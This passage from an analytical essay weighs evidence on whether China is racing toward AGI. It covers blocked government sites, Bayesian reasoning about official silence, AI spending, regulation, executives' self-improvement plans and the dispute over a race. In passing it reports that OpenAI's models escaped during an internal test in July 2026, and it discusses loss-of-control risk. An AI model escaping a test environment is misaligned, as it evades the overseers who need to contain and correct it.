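Closed databases cannot be the main reason these texts have been scarce. The Lancaster study covered military articles published before the restrictions and found little sign of a hidden debate, and RAND's researchers could still use 16 journals afterwards. Explicit warnings also became more common in 2026, with no sign that China had become more open to foreign researchers.

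Another obstacle is that many Chinese government websites cannot be opened from abroad. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official sites through internet connections in 14 countries. More than half did not load, and roughly a tenth explicitly blocked foreign visitors. Brussee attributes the blocking to local officials, whose superiors press them on cybersecurity and judge them partly on it. A ministry's AI page failing to open from abroad is therefore little evidence of the ministry's view of AI, because the ministry may block foreigners from its whole site.

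MERICS, the Mercator Institute for China Studies, distinguishes this kind of blocking from a decline in government publishing, which is sharpest in contested fields such as technology policy. Ministries published 88 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022, according to MERICS figures that Victor quotes. The government also did not publish its latest five-year plan for science and innovation. Chinese scholars can still read and cite pages that are blocked only to foreigners. A researcher who suspects that blocked texts discuss superintelligence could therefore look for them in the footnotes of Chinese articles that remain accessible, but this method would not reveal unpublished documents.

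Some sources disappear after foreigners use them. In 2023 other China specialists criticised two Washington think tanks for citing public Chinese sources that Beijing then restricted. Victor suggests that the US government should consider hiding its use of fragile open sources, much as it protects its secret ones. If analysts follow this advice, published research will omit some of the most revealing Chinese texts, and only a few governments will know of them. But a dead link alone doesn't show that a text was suppressed. The PDF of the army newspaper's AGI issue has vanished, but the article is still on the army's website and several others.

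### How much silence should change a belief

Invented numbers help to show what silence is worth. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.30 that China's leaders are seriously concerned about superintelligence. Concerned leaders might well publish nothing, for any of the reasons above, so the analyst gives silence a probability of 0.70 if they are concerned and 0.95 if they are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the probability of concern after silence:

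(0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.21 ÷ 0.875 = 0.24

In the second product, 0.70 is the starting probability that the leaders are not concerned. The probability that they are concerned falls only from 0.30 to 0.24, because silence was likely whether or not they were concerned.

The leaders' silence in one year is probably not independent of their silence in the next. If one lasting cause, such as a habit of leaving the subject to scientists, kept them quiet throughout, the analyst learns little more from three silent years than from one. If each year had given them an independent chance to speak, three years of silence would lower the analyst's belief much further, to about 0.15.

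Now suppose that an explicit text appears. On the same assumptions its probability is 0.30 if the leaders are concerned and 0.05 if they are not. Starting from 0.24, the analyst calculates:

(0.24 × 0.30) ÷ (0.24 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.05) = 0.072 ÷ 0.110 = 0.65

One text naming the threat is much stronger evidence of concern than the earlier silence was against it. Such a text is six times as likely if there is concern as if there is none, while the silence was only about 1.4 times as likely without concern as with it.

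The result depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that such a text would appear if leaders were unconcerned. That figure suits a text that speaks for the leadership, but unconcerned leaders would be much more willing to let a journal print a scholar's personal warning. If the probability for such an article were 0.20, the estimated probability that leaders are concerned would rise only to 0.32.

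The calculation also assumes that the leaders' concern stayed the same. They may have become concerned in 2026, after Mythos and the July break-in, in which case the earlier silence reflected their views. If the analyst puts the probability that unconcerned leaders changed their minds in between at 0.10, the starting probability for the second step rises from 0.24 to about 0.32, and the explicit text then raises it to 0.73.

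Diplomacy has the opposite effect. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* lists "international signaling on AI safety" as part of Beijing's AI strategy, so leaders might publish a warning to impress foreigners whether or not they believed it. Suppose there is a 0.20 chance that leaders who would otherwise have stayed silent publish for this reason. The probability of an explicit text then rises from 0.30 to 0.44 if they are concerned, and from 0.05 to 0.24 if they are not. The text is now less than twice as likely with concern as without it, so seeing one raises the probability that leaders are concerned only to 0.37.

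| Chance of publishing for diplomatic effect | Probability of a text with concern | Probability of a text without concern | Belief after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The diplomatic motive makes silence rarer by the same proportion whether or not the leaders are concerned, so if they are silent, the probability that they are concerned is still 0.24.

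An analyst has to choose a row for each text. The regulator's 2025 warning was part of a technical framework for Chinese developers, which was poorly suited to impressing Washington, so it probably belongs near the top of the table. The November 2026 article in *Qiushi* is harder to place. It appeared in Chinese in a journal for Party members, but only days before Xi met Trump, so roughly the third row seems reasonable. The same warning would deserve more weight if it had appeared in a month without a summit.

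## Spending, regulation and company aims as a check on the words

Spending, regulation and the plans that executives announce are a useful check on official language about AI, because publishing a warning costs very little, while data centres are expensive and a company loses money when a regulator keeps its product off the market. Chip shortages and sales talk distort this evidence too.

### Chinese and American spending

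Chinese companies will spend about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September report by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium puts American spending on data centres this year at around $800 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *China’s AI financing gap* that the gap in private investment is even wider.

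| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $139 billion | About $800 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
| Yearly recurring revenue from AI models | $10.7 billion | About ten times as much, from OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
| Free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment), first half of 2026 | Minus 16 billion yuan at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | $14 billion at five large companies |

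The United States leads China by a factor of about 6 in infrastructure but 23 in private investment. Large Chinese companies can pay for data centres with bank loans and profits from shopping and advertising, whereas start-ups need investors. This helps explain why DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company "simply can't afford" to train the largest models. The private figures exclude government money, such as a $138 billion national venture fund. In testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution calls robots and other "embodied" AI a key target of that fund.

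The Chinese total is less certain than it looks because reports differ widely on the plans of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which Rhodium identifies as the biggest source of this year's increase. In August, Global Times' *What are China's tech giants betting on with AI spending?* gave a figure of 200 billion yuan for the year. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline uses Singapore dollars) describes discussions of up to 70 billion US dollars, and one person familiar with them expected 400 to 500 billion yuan. The gap between the two reports is at least a fifth of Rhodium's national total.

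Comparisons in dollars also exaggerate the gap, because data centres cost much less to build in China. And capital spending leaves out some of what companies pay for computing power. In the second quarter Tencent made about 51 billion yuan in advance payments related to AI, compared with capital spending of 59 billion yuan. Its capital spending then rose to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

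### How a chip shortage hides intentions

Suppose one government wants its companies to buy $150 billion of computing power to put AI into factories, and another wants its companies to buy $800 billion to build superintelligence. If suppliers can deliver only $139 billion to each country, companies in each will spend $139 billion. An outsider who saw only the spending could not tell which government had which aim.

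Chinese companies' spending on AI has depended partly on how many chips they could get. According to Rhodium Group, Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba could make some of its own and had better access to data centres abroad. Spending doubled in 2026 as domestic chip production grew and Nvidia's H200 chips seemed to become easier to get. Chinese companies evidently wanted more chips than they could get, but the figures do not show whether they wanted the chips to train more capable models or to run existing ones for more customers.

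Money is a second limit. Stan quotes Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, as saying that financing will probably be "more decisive" than chips in the long run. Revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending, and the STAR 50 index of Chinese technology shares fell 43 percent between late July and late November. So China would probably not match American spending even if Washington lifted its export controls.

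Beijing could make up some of the difference itself, so where it directs its money reveals more than the national total. Rhodium expects state investment to keep going to chips rather than to the laboratories that build the most advanced models. Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips took 41 percent of the domestic AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of that market before 2023. Production is still difficult because foreign governments have kept the best chipmaking machines out of China. Chinese factories use older machines that have to print the finest patterns in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises costs.

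A government would spend its money this way if it wanted only to escape dependence on America, or if it planned to pursue AGI later, once it had enough chips. But Beijing's treatment of the H200 is harder to reconcile with a sprint to AGI. After Washington relaxed its controls, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Leaders who thought AGI was a few years away and would decide the contest with America would surely have taken every chip on offer. China's leaders seem to have feared dependence more than delay at that point. Shipments began in August, so the policy may have softened since.

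### What regulators enforce

China's binding rules on generative AI mainly govern the content it produces for the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, or damages the country's image. Before launch, a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithms with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment under the standards that put socialist values first.

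The measures do not apply to AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore let a model design its own successor, or test how well the model breaks into networks, without registering anything under these rules. OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 during an internal test, a stage the Chinese measures do not cover. The exemption suggests the regulator was mostly thinking about what millions of people might read. But the officials who drafted it in 2023 had not yet seen a model break out of a test, and they may have wanted to spare researchers paperwork.

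The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, does cover that stage, warning of AI that competes with people for control. It also proposes five grades of risk, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Including intelligence matters because rules about content apply equally to capable and weak models. However, the framework is only guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law, whereas launching an unregistered chatbot is illegal.

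The official texts of 2026 give more attention to safety, but they set no limit on how capable a model may become. The new version of the framework, released in September, calls loss of control a core risk. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, is the first version of the law to mention AI. Its AI article promises state support for research, training data and computing power, then calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and stronger supervision. Xi and the State Council also usually put support before safeguards.

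Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, take a more favourable view of Chinese regulation in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They point out that the State Council began work on a general AI law in 2023 and that a Party resolution of 2024 proposed an oversight system for AI security. They also mention a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which Chinese scientists and policy specialists launched in Paris in February 2025 with government support. These steps commit people and time, but they do not show which danger the new bodies will work on, since *anquan* can refer to either keeping AI models under human control or suppressing banned opinions.

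One Chinese company, Moonshot, has given up some of its model's abilities for safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above the previous model's 33 percent. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, as Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing knowledge back in.

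Moonshot's decision is better evidence of concern than a speech, because the company could lose customers over a lower score. The concern is about people who use AI to attack networks, the second of Chen Yixin's six threats. Moonshot gave misuse as its reason, but the change could also help a little against loss of control, because a model that is worse at hacking may be less able to escape from a test.

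### What company leaders say they want

Several Chinese executives state their aims much more boldly than the government does. Liang has long said that DeepSeek is pursuing AGI. In 2025 he described three routes the company was betting on: mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text (Zilan Qian, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, ChinaTalk, spring 2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal.

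Zhipu announced the sharpest change of direction in July 2026, when its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a memo that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term revenue and that "Anything short of the summit is failure". The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* lists the memo's four priorities: long and complex tasks, teams of AI agents, "fully self training" in which AI systems create new knowledge by working against one another, and safeguards that grow with the model's abilities. Tang did not say whether the company would slow self-training if the safeguards fell behind.

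These executives also have something to sell. Wu's company rents out computing power, and customers who expect superintelligence will want a lot of it. According to Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout*, investors rewarded Zhipu's focus on human-level AI in July while other technology shares fell. By late November, however, the company's shares were worth about a tenth of their peak. But Zhipu has also committed money to its plans. In September it said that about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising, or up to $3 billion, would go to its next models and its "fully self-training system".

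Four days later, on 17 September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a road map for recursive self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at first only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then chooses how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the final stage it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The improvements have to last beyond a single task and pass to later systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not count.

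The researchers present self-improvement mainly as a way to develop models faster and more cheaply, and as a competitive advantage. They want strict safeguards, including verified test environments where people can check an update before using it. They give no timetable. The Shanghai laboratory's participation is striking because it tests models for dangerous abilities. Its researchers apparently think they can make self-improvement safe, or that others will attempt it anyway.

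Tencent has released Hyra-1.0, which 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes as the company's first research agent designed to improve itself recursively. According to the summary, Hyra learns while working on AI development, natural science and industrial problems. The summary does not show that Hyra can produce a more capable successor, so the label may be premature by the researchers' definition. Tencent also still emphasizes usefulness to customers. Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* translates a June conversation with Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, and its title includes the statement that AI capabilities "must truly land in scenarios", a Chinese business phrase for practical use.

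The term "recursive self-improvement" came into open use in 2026. In the spring, Qian found that Chinese laboratories were doing such work without naming it. The start-up MiniMax said in February that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai had reported that its system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither had mentioned recursive self-improvement, and the institute described its work in the language of the government's AI Plus plan. The term's appearance by September therefore reflects a change in vocabulary as well as in ambition, and a search of Chinese texts for the term a year earlier would have missed the work.

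### Accusations of copying

Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite the chip shortage, and American companies say copying is part of the reason. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models (training their own on its outputs) on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was querying their models. The Information reported in April 2026 that Tencent's latest model probably owed some of its success to Anthropic. China's Commerce Ministry rejects the general accusation.

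The accusers have a stake in this, because they lose customers to cheap Chinese models and a charge of theft strengthens the case for export controls. But three competing companies have described much the same method. Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious, but thinks they explain only part of China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and Chinese laboratories publish genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way for a model to attend to only the relevant parts of a long text, which saves memory and computing power.

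Distilling an American model is poor evidence of a company's ultimate aims, because a company short of chips has a reason to do it whether it hopes to reach AGI or to sell a cheap customer-service agent. Distillation matters more for judging China's position. To the extent that Chinese models depend on it, they can stay close behind American models but cannot overtake them that way, and they would fall further behind if American companies managed to stop it.

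### The dispute over a race to AGI

Some foreign specialists see no race to AGI in this record, or at least none run by the state. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and they see no sign of a huge state project to build it. In their account, the race is between American companies, which use the fear of a Chinese victory to argue against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and largely agree with it.

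Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. On this view, Chinese companies are competing instead to make models efficient, to spread their use and to build them into cars, phones and robots. But Chan also says that a lack of chips and capital pushed the companies towards efficiency. Their focus on it is therefore weaker evidence of what they want, because a company that wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would also work on efficiency.

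Matthew Johnson takes the opposite position in an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation. He argues that the Party sees AGI research and wide adoption as two halves of one strategy, so evidence of adoption is not evidence against a race. He traces official support for 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan through a Beijing research institute founded in 2020, city and provincial programmes from 2023, and a Chinese Academy of Sciences centre in 2024. He concludes that the AI Plus plan of August 2025 made AGI a national benchmark.

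Much of this depends on translating 通用人工智能 as AGI rather than general-purpose AI. Johnson cites the Beijing city government's 2023 measures as the first systematic local policy on AGI. Chan, in the newsletter High Capacity, finds that the measures offer the usual support for computing power, data and applications, and that the city seems to use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. The table compares the two interpretations of the most important documents.

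| Document | If the subject is AGI | If the subject is general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | A search for "new paths toward AGI" | Ordinary support for the AI industry |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | AGI at the core of industrial strategy | Large models that can do many jobs, for use in factories |
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | AI agents as an applied form of AGI | Adoption targets, with no mention of AGI |
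| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | A separate goal, alongside general-purpose models | Hard to maintain |

Johnson's case is weakest on the national documents of 2025. The industry ministry spoke of 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", rather than 通用人工智能, "artificial general intelligence". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI Plus plan does not refer to AGI or superintelligence, so Johnson has to infer the goal from the plan's passages on AI agents. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's position. Johnson's article is also inconsistent about early policy. It first quotes the 2017 plan as using 通用人工智能, then says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

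The Beijing research institute is much better evidence for Johnson. Its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of human beings, which can hardly be called ordinary general-purpose AI. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* adds that Chinese scientific papers describe attempts to reproduce human reasoning, creativity and even awareness, and that many credible scholars take the search for AGI seriously. This shows that the state pays people to work on AGI. A race also requires a belief that arriving first is worth large sacrifices elsewhere, and Johnson offers little evidence of that belief.

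### What has changed since they wrote

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 partly settles how to translate 通用人工智能. It directs officials to "explore" paths to 通用人工智能 in one sentence, and to promote general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and models for particular industries in the next. Qian argues that the drafters must have meant two different things, and that the older, looser reading of 通用人工智能 is no longer safe. Johnson could fairly cite this as support. But the sentence on 通用人工智能 sets no date or budget, and Qian, who calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary.

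Even if the term means AGI, Chinese scientists often imagine a different machine from the one American laboratories expect. Many of them think human-level intelligence requires a body, or at least long experience of the physical world. One of them is Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed Xi and the Politburo on AI in April 2025. According to Qian, Zheng thinks an AGI has to cope with physical surroundings and other people, not just process data. A government that accepted this idea would subsidise robots, and an American watching for giant data centres might conclude that it had no interest in AGI.

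Company behaviour has moved towards Johnson's view since all three authors wrote. Transformer cited Zhipu's total funding of around $2 billion as evidence that Chinese laboratories were not seriously chasing AGI, but Zhipu then raised $5 billion in one go. Chan cited Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years. Alibaba's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan, more than 50% above the plan's quarterly average. Officials have also shown more urgency, reportedly pushing Chinese companies to match Anthropic's Mythos.

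Even so, the main claim of Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Chan is about the state, and it has held up better than their account of the companies. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need if AGI requires training on an American scale. Global Times described the spending boom in August as fully "market-led". A state newspaper has reason to say so, because foreign governments distrust state-directed companies, but the companies' negative cash flows and falling share prices do suggest that they are taking their own risks. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in August 2026, takes a position between the two camps. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

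### What nobody can see

All of these authors rely on public evidence, and the defence sector publishes little that would settle the dispute. Johnson mentions the military only in passing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not discuss military spending on AI. Chan says that the military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, which could be true whether or not China has a programme to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues add the qualifier "at any rate in public" when they say that China is not obviously behaving as if it were racing.

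A project on the American scale would be difficult to hide in China, where Tencent has struggled to buy chips, because somebody would notice where the chips had gone. A smaller project would be easier to conceal, because researchers could use Chinese-made chips and start from open-weight models, and they would not need to register a system that the public never used.

Secrecy can itself reveal a weapons programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing articles on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy or technology controls in AI like those of the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories still publish technical reports and release the weights of their best models. The government would presumably forbid this if it considered the models decisive weapons.

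That openness may not last. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes public reports that Beijing was considering limits on the export of China's most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to stop releasing weights. A ban on selling to American companies would look like retaliation for chip controls. Stopping laboratories from publishing weights at all would lose China the foreign users it has worked to win, and would be much stronger evidence that its leaders had begun to treat the models themselves as strategic assets.
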